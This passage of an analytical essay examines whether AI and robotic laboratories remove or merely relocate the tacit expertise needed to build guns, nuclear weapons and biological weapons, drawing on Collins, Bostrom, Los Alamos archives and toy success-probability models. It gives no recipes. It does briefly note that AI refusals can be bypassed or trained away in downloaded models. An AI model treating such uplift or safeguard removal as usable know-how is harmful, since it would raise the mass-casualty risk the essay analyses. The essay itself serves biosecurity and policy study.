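Some of the increase came from police learning to recognize these weapons and becoming more likely to report them, so the count doesn't directly measure how many people made guns. Many of the guns also came from kits, and the figures don't show how many their owners made with a printer or another machine. Kits still require skilled manufacturing, but a factory does that work before the customer buys the kit.

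Price and convenience mattered as well as skill. When the Supreme Court upheld federal rules on gun kits in March 2025, it noted that equipment and materials had once been too expensive for most people to make reliable guns themselves. The effect of cheaper machines can therefore be mistaken for a reduced need for skill, and the tracing figures don't distinguish between the two.

The spread of these guns also depended on a large hobby market and on makers who could share designs and advice openly. Builders of nuclear and biological weapons have neither. Still, people who had never worked in a machine shop became able to do gun work that once required a gunsmith's skills.

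## Does automation remove the need for skill or move it?

Someone who assembles a gun from a kit doesn't need a gunsmith's skill, because that skill has moved to the factory that made the parts. Some analysts expect AI and robots to move skill in weapons work too, rather than eliminate it, and they find this reassuring.

If automation moves the need for skill, whether that is reassuring depends on where the need goes. If a supplier has the skill and will serve anyone, the builder no longer needs it. But if the builder's old task is replaced by a new one, such as calibrating a robot or judging a chatbot's advice, the builder still needs expertise, though of a different kind.

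### The new jobs

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes the fullest case that automation moves the need for skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks they looked at what the technology could do and overlooked the work it created.

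Part of that work is running the new tools. Olvera writes that drug companies already have automated systems that reproduce an experienced scientist's small judgments, but that experts have to recalibrate them for each new workflow. The growth model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes a similar effect in ordinary jobs, where automation can create new tasks such as prompt engineering (wording requests to an AI model).

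Someone also has to adapt the procedure to each site, because its author wrote it for one laboratory's equipment, supplies and staff. The adaptation took three of the five years at Stepnogorsk.

Advice from AI also needs checking. Beginners often can't do this, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even an expert would have to test an answer in the laboratory. AI therefore replaces some of the work of finding an answer with the work of checking it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests, as Hong and colleagues did, that people with some training may gain more from AI than beginners do.

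Finally, the separate stages have to fit together. Secret programs have more trouble with this because they buy equipment wherever they can, and the pieces may not be compatible.

Earlier programs struggled with all four jobs. These jobs show where skill moved in the past, but engineers may be able to automate them too.

### Automating the new jobs

AI systems have already started to automate skilled laboratory work. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote the control scripts for a liquid-handling robot, a job that used to take a specialist, and the robot produced the expected result in three laboratory tests (Chan et al.). In another system, BioMARS, AI agents write a procedure, translate it into instructions for a two-armed robot and check for mistakes. It grew cells about as well as people did by hand. A Toronto system can also adapt a robot's movements to a new room.

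A new skill may be useful only briefly. Prompt engineering became useful when chatbots appeared, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models already handle badly worded questions much better. Even the most skeptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

Each round of automation may create another job, but the jobs could keep getting smaller. Suppose a task takes an expert 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and each round cuts the remaining expert work to a tenth. After three rounds, only two hours remain. A company would consider the problem solved, but a beginner who doesn't know an expert might still be stuck, especially if those two hours involve the hardest judgments.

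*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents an economic model of how far automation will go when machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. If the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for too little of another, investment favors the difficult tasks with little data, and automation keeps advancing. If the tasks can easily replace each other, investment may keep going to the tasks machines already do well, and automation could remain limited to those.

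The steps in building a weapon are complements, so doing nine of them very well doesn't make up for failing the tenth. This suggests that automation would eventually reach the hard steps, but that depends on somebody investing in automating them. Companies have good reasons to automate the steps that weapons work shares with medicine or manufacturing, but only a government is likely to pay for the rest.

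Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give a reason to think the process never ends. As long as scientists invent things, they will develop new know-how that they haven't yet written down. For example, the laser builders passed on a successful arrangement of the parts before most of them understood why it mattered, and the written explanation came later.

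This is a good argument about research, but someone copying an old weapon doesn't need the latest know-how. The centrifuges Kemp describes became easier to build because the design stayed the same while ordinary engineers became more capable. Frontier research could always require new skills, even as a builder satisfied with an old design needs less and less skill.

### Collins on collective knowledge

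In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins expects collective knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society, to resist automation. The other two kinds of tacit knowledge are bodily skill and know-how that people haven't shared. Collins accepts that people could in principle make both explicit, and he counts building a machine that does the job as a way of doing so. But he says collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", and adds that he isn't making a prophecy.

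Collins (2010) treats balancing on a bicycle as a bodily skill, but riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge, an understanding of how other people behave on the road. Similarly, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how imperfect an acceptable loaf can be, because that depends on the customers.

Whether a weapon works depends much less on social convention. Collective knowledge probably matters more during the project, when a team has to decide which odd results to ignore, whose reports to trust and when to give up on an approach.

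Collins's record on automation is mixed. According to Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, Collins argued that computers would never drive to a destination in traffic, which they now do. Lowney thinks Collins was right that driving involves an important social skill, but complains that critics who set limits on what machines can do have to keep revising them. This makes the idea of collective knowledge hard to use in a forecast. If it means whatever machines can't do yet, it can't be used to predict which tasks they will be unable to do in ten years.

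Lowney also rejects the idea that a skill becomes explicit once a machine has it. A neural network combines many small cues in ways that its programmers can't easily follow, much as Polanyi's skilled person relies on details without attending to them. Similarly, *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning that rules they never state still affect their behavior. A builder may not care whether a machine's skill is tacit or explicit until the machine fails and nobody can look up what it was doing.

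*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from each other, not that a society has knowledge of its own. If so, a machine might be able to acquire the knowledge by interacting with many individuals, without joining a society.

### Collins since ChatGPT

Collins has become more open to the possibility that machines could acquire collective knowledge. Before ChatGPT, he argued that deep learning had not brought AI close to human thought, as Baum (2020) recounts in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says that language models come closer than any earlier AI to learning the way members of a society do.

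He still sees a large difference, because the models learn from the internet, while children first learn from a small group of people who describe the world consistently. An AI would need to grow up in something like a family, understand speech, and recognize objects. He writes that these abilities "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology".

Some of his own research program also supports the case for machines. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) argues that people can sometimes understand a practice through spoken language alone. Its example is people whose disabilities keep them from taking part in an activity but who can still talk about it as well as anyone. If so, an AI may not need a body to acquire at least some collective knowledge. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, goes further and describes language models as a condensed form of humanity's cultural and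 technical output.

Collins and Thorne reply that experts share much of what they know only in conversation within small, closed groups, so it never reaches the internet. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking their method. One of them called it "professionally done", but they all decided not to pursue it. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, and the style and the pattern of citations seemed wrong to them. A language model could pick up some of these clues from text, but it wouldn't have spent years hearing which work physicists take seriously.

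In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also tested 20 language models with a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, which contain a car and two goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching. The researchers kept ten of the 14 human answers, all of which considered that a survivor might prefer a goat.

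The models in this small test are now old. Collins and Thorne also expected models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, but said this would only mean that people had discussed it online. Their view is therefore difficult to disprove with any single puzzle. A fairer test would be to keep inventing new puzzles and see whether newer models fail as often. LabBench provides more relevant evidence for Collins, because its AI agents had the knowledge they needed but often failed to identify which laboratory records mattered.

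*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test of about 1,200 concepts. One AI model labeled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ended with a surprise. Another saw the labels and tried to write the instruction that had produced them. The researchers then checked how well the new instruction reproduced the labels on other texts, and estimated how the results would change with more capable models.

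They expected only 65 concepts to stay out of the models' reach. These mostly involved identity and awareness of social groups, such as a comedian's voice. Examples didn't help much with them. People agreed with each other fairly well on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with.

This fits Collins's idea surprisingly well, but the 65 are only about 5% of the total. The test also covered only what one model could convey to another through text, so it provides little evidence about what a model could learn by working alongside people.

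Collins's view is even less reassuring about biology. Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving many well-defined puzzles. They think machines could contribute to such sciences, and give molecular biology as an example. So even if Collins is right about collective knowledge, much of the laboratory work that worries biosecurity experts may not depend on it.

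### Teams of AI agents

A team's communal knowledge is narrower than collective knowledge in Collins's sense, and AI agents may acquire it more easily. Human colleagues forget things, leave, and keep some know-how to themselves. Agents can share a complete record of their work, and their owner can save and copy the whole team. A project run this way might avoid the loss of knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes when a human team breaks up.

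The systems in Chan and colleagues' review already divide work among specialized agents. One, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

But a shared record doesn't guarantee good judgment. Heumann's reviewing agent accepted much of the code that the other agents had invented. Good human teams have members who know when to distrust a colleague, and agents built from the same model may be too alike to do this well. Heumann could still test the code automatically against the original game, but a weapons project would often have no such convenient reference.

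### A chain of ten steps

A simple calculation shows why the same automation can solve one project's problem and leave another with almost no chance of success. In this example, a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step's result is independent of the others. The percentages are invented.

If a project has ten steps and each has a 60% chance of success, the whole project succeeds only about 0.6% of the time. If machines raise eight of those steps to 99%, its chance rises to about 33%.

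In a harder project, the other two steps succeed only 5% of the time. The same automation raises the project's chance of success from about 0.004% to 0.2%.

| Success rate of the two steps left to people | Project's chance before automation | After automation | Attempts for even odds, before | Attempts for even odds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 33% | About 115 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% | About 16,500 | About 300 |

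Automation makes success about 55 times as likely in both projects, but the harder one still almost always fails. A trial that reported only the relative improvement would not show this difference.

The example also shows that automation can make the remaining experts more valuable. Suppose an expert joins the harder project and raises its two weak steps from 5% to 60%. After automation, this adds 33 percentage points to the project's chance of success, compared with only 0.6 before.

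Economists have used similar models since 1993, when Michael Kremer described production as a series of tasks in which one failure can ruin the whole product. He named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends his model to workers who each do two tasks.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that the benefits of AI also depend on whether the steps it can do are next to each other. A company may give AI a step that people do better so that the AI can carry out an unbroken series of steps. The paper also found that companies are more likely to use AI for a step when they use it for the steps on either side.

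The ten-step example can also include handovers between people and machines. There is one handover if the two manual steps come at the end, and there are four if the steps are in two separate places in the middle. If one handover in ten goes wrong, the easier project's 33% chance falls to 30% with one handover and 22% with four. A builder could reduce this problem of fitting stages together by automating a step, even badly, just to avoid a handover.

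### Trying again

A builder can make up for a low success rate by repeating the work. At 33%, two attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. At 0.2%, the builder needs about 300. Few groups could make that many attempts, but the odds of at least one success are the same if 300 groups each try once. A government worried about every possible builder therefore can't ignore the harder project just because each attempt will almost certainly fail.

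Repetition helps only if the builder notices failures, because someone who wrongly thinks the first attempt worked will stop there. Noticing failures early also saves work. In the harder project, a builder who discovers a failure only at the end needs an average of about 430 complete runs, or more than 4,000 steps, to succeed. A builder who notices every failure immediately and can repeat just that step needs an average of only 48 steps.

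In practice, builders will notice some failures and miss others. The next table shows the harder project's chance of success if the builder catches a given share of the failures in the two weak steps and repeats those steps as often as necessary, without getting better at the steps themselves.

| Share of failures noticed | Project's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 11% |
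| 99% | 65% |
| All | 92% |

Reliable checking can therefore make a nearly hopeless project likely to succeed, even if the builder still fails 19 times out of 20 at the hardest steps. A good automatic test could matter more than a more dexterous robot. The table assumes that builders can make unlimited attempts and that a failure doesn't spoil earlier work. Both assumptions may be false for a secret program, which often can't test the finished weapon.

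### When the steps depend on each other

The steps in real projects are rarely independent. In the harder project, both weak steps might require the same know-how, so that they always succeed or fail together. The project's chance of success would then be 4.6%, about 20 times as high as before, and one good teacher could fix both. Multiplying the steps' success rates as if they were independent would make this project look much harder than it is.

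Dependence between steps can also make a project harder. A step may produce something that passes inspection but is slightly worse than the next step needs. The whole process could therefore fail even if each step works well when tested separately. This is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to consider the whole process instead of one stage.

Repeated attempts may depend on each other too. A 33% success rate could mean that every builder succeeds a third of the time, or that a third of builders always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, trying again doesn't help. A builder who misunderstands the procedure will make the same mistake 300 times, and so might an AI model with the wrong idea about a machine. But people and machines can learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

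### Telling removal from relocation

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure what Turner calls the expertise a user must bring, rather than count the experts in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues recommend testing planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. The ten-step example suggests that researchers should also test complete, harmless projects.

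| What to observe | Favors removal | Favors relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete projects | Beginners finish them more often as the separate steps improve | The steps improve, but beginners still rarely finish |
| Beginners and experts with the same machines | They do about equally well | Experts keep a large lead |
| Moving to a new site | The system adapts itself within days | Specialists have to spend months on it |
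| Expert time for each new task | It falls toward zero, including setup and repair | It stays about the same, but goes to different jobs |
| Undetected failures | The system finds and corrects them without help | Only an experienced person notices them |

By the first of these measures, the Active Site trial suggests that AI moves the need for skill more than it removes it, because AI helped beginners get further but did not help them finish. The trial had only nine successes, though, which is too few to be sure. A trial with a robotic laboratory would be a stronger test, especially if it used a task the laboratory's designers hadn't prepared for and researchers repeated it in a different building.

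## What happens to restraint when machines hold the skill?

The need for skilled people has helped to restrain weapons programs in two ways. People forget, retire and die, so a country that stops making a weapon gradually loses the ability to make it. People can also refuse to do the work, or tell outsiders about it. Machines with these skills would weaken both restraints, but how much would depend on which skills they had and who controlled them.

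### Forgetting the bomb

In the 1990s, most experts assumed that nobody could uninvent nuclear weapons. One group of prominent American scholars wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that the physics would survive in textbooks, but doubted that the tacit knowledge would. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for "say, two generations", everyone with the know-how would die without passing it on. A later government might have the old documents, and even some old weapons, but it would have to reinvent the bomb, as the Soviet Union and Britain largely did when they set out to copy the American one.

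They compared this to Stone Age toolmaking. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the lost skill of shaping flint, but they had to teach themselves, and it is hard to tell whether they do it the way the original toolmakers did.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that nuclear weapons could be reinvented, possibly faster than the first time. Anyone who tried would already know the bomb could work. Nuclear power stations and conventional weapons factories would have preserved some of the relevant skills, and there might be a shorter route to a crude weapon. They therefore compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. In a world with open borders and good intelligence agencies, other governments might notice a country's attempt to rebuild before it succeeded, especially if that country also had to produce new bomb material.

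This claim is fairly modest, and more convincing than the word "uninvention" suggests, because it only requires relearning to take longer than detection. But anything that speeds up relearning gives other governments less warning.

The two sociologists also thought uninvention could happen by accident, in a country that kept its weapons but stopped testing them and designing new ones. When Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993, several worried about this. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". The same person suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons, and the record contains no objection.

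Twenty years later, Buffett (2013) thought the danger was closer. In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, written as an Air Force officer at the Air War College, she argued that the United States might forget how to make nuclear weapons before it decided to give them up. American weapons designed to last ten years were more than 20 years old, and the last people who had designed and tested one were about to retire. Their successors could not get the same experience, because a new design had typically needed six test explosions. Buffett wanted to preserve the knowledge because she thought a credible deterrent required it.

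Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who works at Los Alamos, argues that weapons knowledge changes more than it disappears. He points out that it is spread over many specialties, of which design is only one, and depends on how the specialists coordinate their work. When conditions change, people reorganize and develop new know-how. For example, an engineer who has never seen a nuclear test may know much more than her predecessors did about how an old weapon ages.

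Sims is probably right about a laboratory that stays open, with thousands of staff and a large budget. His reply is weaker against the original thought experiment, in which all the work stops for two generations. If the knowledge depends on coordination, closing the laboratory could destroy some of that knowledge immediately, while every expert is still alive.

Nobody has tested the thought experiment. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it far from clear that the main nuclear powers would order new types of weapon in the foreseeable future. But Los Alamos is now developing the W93, a submarine warhead that *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026) calls the first new US weapon in nearly 30 years. The pause lasted about one generation, and the laboratories stayed open throughout.

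### Making disarmament hard to reverse

A country that disarmed might want to lose its know-how so that its neighbors could trust it not to rearm. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Ritchie, who teaches politics at the University of York, treats this as one part of a larger task. Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee permanent disarmament, because a sufficiently determined state could probably rebuild its weapons. The process can only make rebuilding harder and less attractive.

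Ritchie describes a nuclear arsenal as a system of four elements: materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. The meanings include beliefs about what the weapons are for and whether a respectable country should have them. The system works only if all four stay connected. In *weak* decline, a country stops making the weapons but keeps everything else in place, so restarting is fairly easy. In *strong* decline, the factories are gone, the experts have died or changed careers, and the remaining elements are no longer connected.

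Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, military officers saw less of a future in nuclear careers, and the laboratories lost experienced staff. Critics complained of "self-imposed structural disarmament". The government then acted to stop weak decline from becoming strong decline. The case shows that a nuclear program can start to deteriorate without anyone deciding to end it, and that a rich government can stop this if it acts early. Ritchie admits that his argument about complete disarmament is speculative, since no established nuclear power has tried it.

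Whether people forget how to build nuclear weapons may matter less than what the weapons mean to them. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people can abandon a bad idea without forgetting it. One of its examples is Project Orion, a plan for a rocket driven by nuclear explosions, which was abandoned without anyone having to suppress the knowledge behind it. But a rocket gives its owner no power over a neighbor who lacks one, whereas a government that secretly kept a few nuclear weapons in a disarmed world could gain a great deal. Loss of skill is therefore still useful as a safeguard against governments that might change their minds.

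Some strategists would prefer that disarmed states keep the skill. Under "virtual deterrence", each state would discourage attack by being able to make weapons again. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a writer named Ford, who objects that lost skills in weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn". A country might therefore discover in a crisis that it could not rebuild the weapons it was counting on.

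### Eighty years of documents

Los Alamos is trying hard to preserve the knowledge it has gained from eight decades of weapons work. Its archive holds millions of documents, and *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes an AI tool called Terrier that helps staff search them. The laboratory first mapped the concepts in weapons work and the connections between them, partly by interviewing experts. Software turns scanned pages into text, and language models summarize each document, pick out keywords and suggest additions to the map for experts to review. The program's manager estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the collection.

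Staff with the right clearance can now use a chatbot to search more than two million documents. It returns results from those documents and takes follow-up questions.

Terrier mostly preserves explicit knowledge, since it can only find what somebody recorded. But it probably recovers some weak tacit knowledge too, because a fact that nobody can find among millions of pages is, in practice, almost as lost as one that nobody wrote down. A detail missing from the official report may appear in a forgotten memo, and an engineer who doesn't know the old term for something may still find it through the map.

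The laboratory's other methods come closer to capturing tacit knowledge. According to Gibson, a team there has made more than 100 videos of staff explaining their work and decisions, many of whom were about to retire. The W93 engineers are recording why they make each choice, for whoever builds the next weapon. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, regrets that his generation didn't do this. Knowledge "went from one brain to another", he says, and much of it is now gone.

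Los Alamos still doesn't rely on the archive alone. Its three-year course for weapons scientists takes 10 to 15 people at a time, who study for up to 20 hours a week. One of the laboratory's physicists says that people in weapons design need five to ten years to become truly productive, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees gave much the same figures in the 1990s. The laboratory estimates that one online package saves each new W93 employee 55 hours of searching. Better access to documents may therefore have shortened some of the learning, but it has not removed the apprenticeship.

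### A skill that doesn't retire

A machine that could perform the skill would be very different from one that finds documents about it. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only explicit knowledge of the bomb. A modern spy who stole a model that had learned to do the work would also take some of the tacit knowledge.

Human skill fades unless people maintain it, so rearming becomes harder the longer a country stays disarmed. A stored model would preserve the skill until someone deleted it. In Ritchie's terms, the country's competencies could remain in weak decline indefinitely. Its neighbors would have to trust that it had deleted every copy, because inspectors can count warheads and visit reactors but have no comparable way to check for a hidden file. Virtual deterrence might become more reliable, but each side would have more reason to fear that the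 other could rearm first.

The stored skill would still not fully replace a working program. A robot trained on one set of machines might be useless with their replacements 40 years later, when the old suppliers had closed and the materials had changed slightly. Someone would have to recalibrate it, and without nuclear tests nobody could be sure the result was right. The country would also need bomb material, which is why MacKenzie and Spinardi considered control of it essential to any attempt at uninvention.

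### How automation could interrupt apprenticeship

While machines learn skills, people may stop passing them on. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents an economic model of how this could happen. In the model, people live for two periods, first as beginners and then as experts. Each expert needs several routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by beginners, and each beginner acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works for. Beginners can't borrow against their future earnings, so they work in exchange for their training.

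The best experts can each train more than one beginner, and the least skilled experts train nobody. The average level of skill therefore rises with each generation. In the model, the economy grows each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^θ

where N is the number of tasks in a project, I is the number that machines can do, and θ is higher when exceptional experts are more common. N − I is then the number of beginners that each working expert trains.

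Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each expert trains 1.7 beginners, and output grows by about 30% a generation. If machines take over half a task more, each expert trains only 1.2 beginners, and growth falls to about 10%. Output at first jumps by 68%, because machines do the work better and the beginners they displace go to work for less skilled experts, who can now afford to produce. But those beginners learn from worse teachers. By the third generation after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation, and it falls further behind after that.

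This can happen without anyone losing a job, because it depends on whom the beginners work for. Automation could also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI points toward displacement. For example, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. Nobody has yet traced where the displaced juniors went or what they learned there.

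In the main version of the model, human skill grows more slowly but doesn't shrink. The machines do only routine work, so they never hold the experts' tacit knowledge, and the model doesn't show human expertise fading while machines retain it. Ide only raises the possibility, in closing, that AI could encode and apply tacit knowledge at scale.

The model assumes that beginners inherit their mentor's skill perfectly and never lose it, which is too optimistic for work that people rarely get to practice. A weapons laboratory that trains 10 to 15 people at a time could lose a specialty if it stopped recruiting for a few years because software was doing the recruits' work. The country might still keep its arsenal, and even expand it more easily, but fewer people would understand the weapons well enough to object to what the machines were doing.

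### Skill as a filter

The second kind of restraint depends on who has the skill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that causing mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to make a biological weapon has probably spent years in training, which takes discipline, and has a good career to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random is less likely to have completed that training. Amodei fears that AI could give such a person the ability to make a weapon anyway.

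Scarce skill protects the public even if trained people are no better than anyone else, because it limits how many people are both willing and able to commit mass murder. As an invented example, if one person in a million would commit mass murder given the ability, and 100,000 people have the necessary skill, there would be an average of 0.1 people with both. If machines gave the same ability to 100 million people, the average would be 100. The protection from scarce skill is greater if training also tends to exclude dangerous people.

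The claim about character has some exceptions. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor at Berkeley, killed three people with mail bombs. Aum Shinrikyo had few useful biologists, but a chemist with a master's degree led its work on poison gas. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers were greatly overrepresented among violent Islamists.

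A handful of cases among millions of trained people fits Amodei's argument fairly well, since he claimed only that the combination is rare. The cases do show that education doesn't guarantee good character, and Gambetta and Hertog's finding suggests that some kinds of training may not filter out violent people at all. Scarce skill also helped investigators in the anthrax case, because they could concentrate on the limited number of people who had the training and access to the right material. That would have been impossible if anyone with a machine could have done it.

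The need for skilled people has done much less to restrain governments. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons program. Many were well educated and had a great deal to lose, but making weapons was itself a good career for them. A government can offer its scientists money and status, tell them that the enemy is making the same weapons, and threaten those who hesitate.

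### People who refuse or talk

A few scientists did refuse to work on nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. In 1957, 18 leading West German physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, publicly declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. But Rotblat's departure didn't delay the Manhattan Project, and West Germany had already promised its allies not to make such weapons. Refusal matters most when the people who refuse are hard to replace, and automation would make them easier to replace.

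Informing has probably mattered more. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, described its work to a British newspaper and supplied photographs. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons program was. Neither disclosure ended the program it exposed. Insiders can also spread weapons by talking, as Fuchs did.

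A smaller team has fewer people who might inform outsiders. The next table illustrates this with an assumed 1% chance that each member does so in any year, independently of the others.

| People | Years | Chance that at least one informs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 3% |

Automation could reduce both the number of people and the time they need, so its effect on secrecy could be large. But 1% is much too high for a frightened or loyal workforce. The Soviet program employed many people, yet it ran for more than 15 years after the country signed the treaty banning biological weapons before a senior insider like Pasechnik defected. This suggests that witnesses were a weak restraint on a police state, so smaller teams would make less difference there than in a country where people can talk to journalists.

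Smaller teams also make secrecy easier. The leader of a large secret program has to vet people, watch them and keep them apart, which stops them from learning from each other. A leader with three people and a machine has few people to vet, watch or keep apart. A leader who could get competence from a machine could also choose people for loyalty alone, and that would remove one of the main reasons that Iraq's program and Aum Shinrikyo's failed.

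Other governments have ways besides informers to learn about a weapons program. Mackenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence knew about South Africa's relatively small, covert nuclear program and could follow it in reasonable detail. A program may leave traces in its purchases, buildings and electricity use, and automation could add to these because the program would have to obtain robots and spare parts. Such traces are more useful for detecting a nuclear program than a small biological one, which might look much like any other laboratory.

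### Machines and operators that refuse

Machines can refuse too, because AI companies train their models to turn down dangerous requests. The companies can also close a user's account or alert the authorities. A remote laboratory can reject an order, and its staff may notice a problem that its software missed. A model's refusals are in one respect more reliable than human conscience, since a company can apply the same rule to every user at once, though a way around the rule may also work for every user. Developers can also leave out refusals, as in the models that the Active Site trial used. People who download a model to their own computers can often train it to stop refusing, and no company monitors their requests. A government that builds its own model and laboratory can set up both to accept all of its requests.

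## How soon could the expertise barrier disappear?

Many people who disagree about how high the expertise barrier is today expect machines to lower it eventually. They disagree more about when this will happen and who will benefit first.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

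Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that a real bomb needs material that is very hard to produce.

The expertise barrier could become too low to prevent disaster long before it disappears. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that killed billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

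Bostrom's argument assumes that technology keeps advancing and that some undiscovered technology would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. It also assumes that the world stays roughly as it is now, with police unable to reliably stop every individual or small group, no global authority able to make countries cooperate, and a few people willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this "vulnerable world hypothesis" an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

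He gives no date but expects a delay. A dangerous new technology may at first need special equipment and trained people, and it could take several years before an average person could master it. During those years, closer screening of laboratory staff could reduce the risk.

Bostrom expects much less from reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction. He assumes that a new technology would be about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, and so on up to everyone alive. That range covers about four factors of ten, so halving the number of willing people would seldom change the outcome, and he estimates that it would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same arithmetic, a skill barrier that kept out 999 of every 1,000 people would cover three of those four factors of ten and could remove roughly three-quarters of the risk.

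### Objections to the urn

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson was skeptical that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he had never seen data showing such a trend. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons using a standard index of lethality and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg also noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

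This is a good reason to doubt that the trend has already begun. It is weaker evidence about the future, because automation might replace those support teams.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing at random from an urn. He argues that technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance and avoid the dangerous branches. He also argues that the number of people who want to cause destruction isn't fixed, and that opposing totalitarianism, which radicalizes people, could reduce it. But a map would help little with laboratory robots, because the robots that could lower the expertise barrier are the same ones that companies want for developing medicines.

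In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) places that hypothesis at one end of a scale and a "Friendly World Hypothesis" at the other, in which it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever find a simple recipe for catastrophe. He also points out that whether such a recipe would work depends on facts about the world as well as on the laws of physics. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Better defenses could therefore keep the world fairly safe even after dangerous skills became common.

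### A dispute about timing

Olvera considers tacit knowledge a real barrier today, but she writes that "none" of its difficulties is permanent. Even her most skeptical interviewees expected laboratory robots to make expertise transferable eventually. She expects automated laboratories to take over more of the skilled work as they grow in number and variety.

One reader, who had worked with DNA, replied that she was exaggerating. The reader thought ordinary college training covers most of what she described, and blamed Aum Shinrikyo's failure on "freakish incompetence". Still, the reader did not expect biological weapons to become a huge problem very soon.

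The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* falls between the two. According to the paper, physical obstacles such as laboratories, trained staff and equipment "still matter, but they are weakening". All three sources could be right about the direction and still be decades apart on timing, because "eventually" and "weakening" are compatible with almost any date.

### How well did forecasters do?

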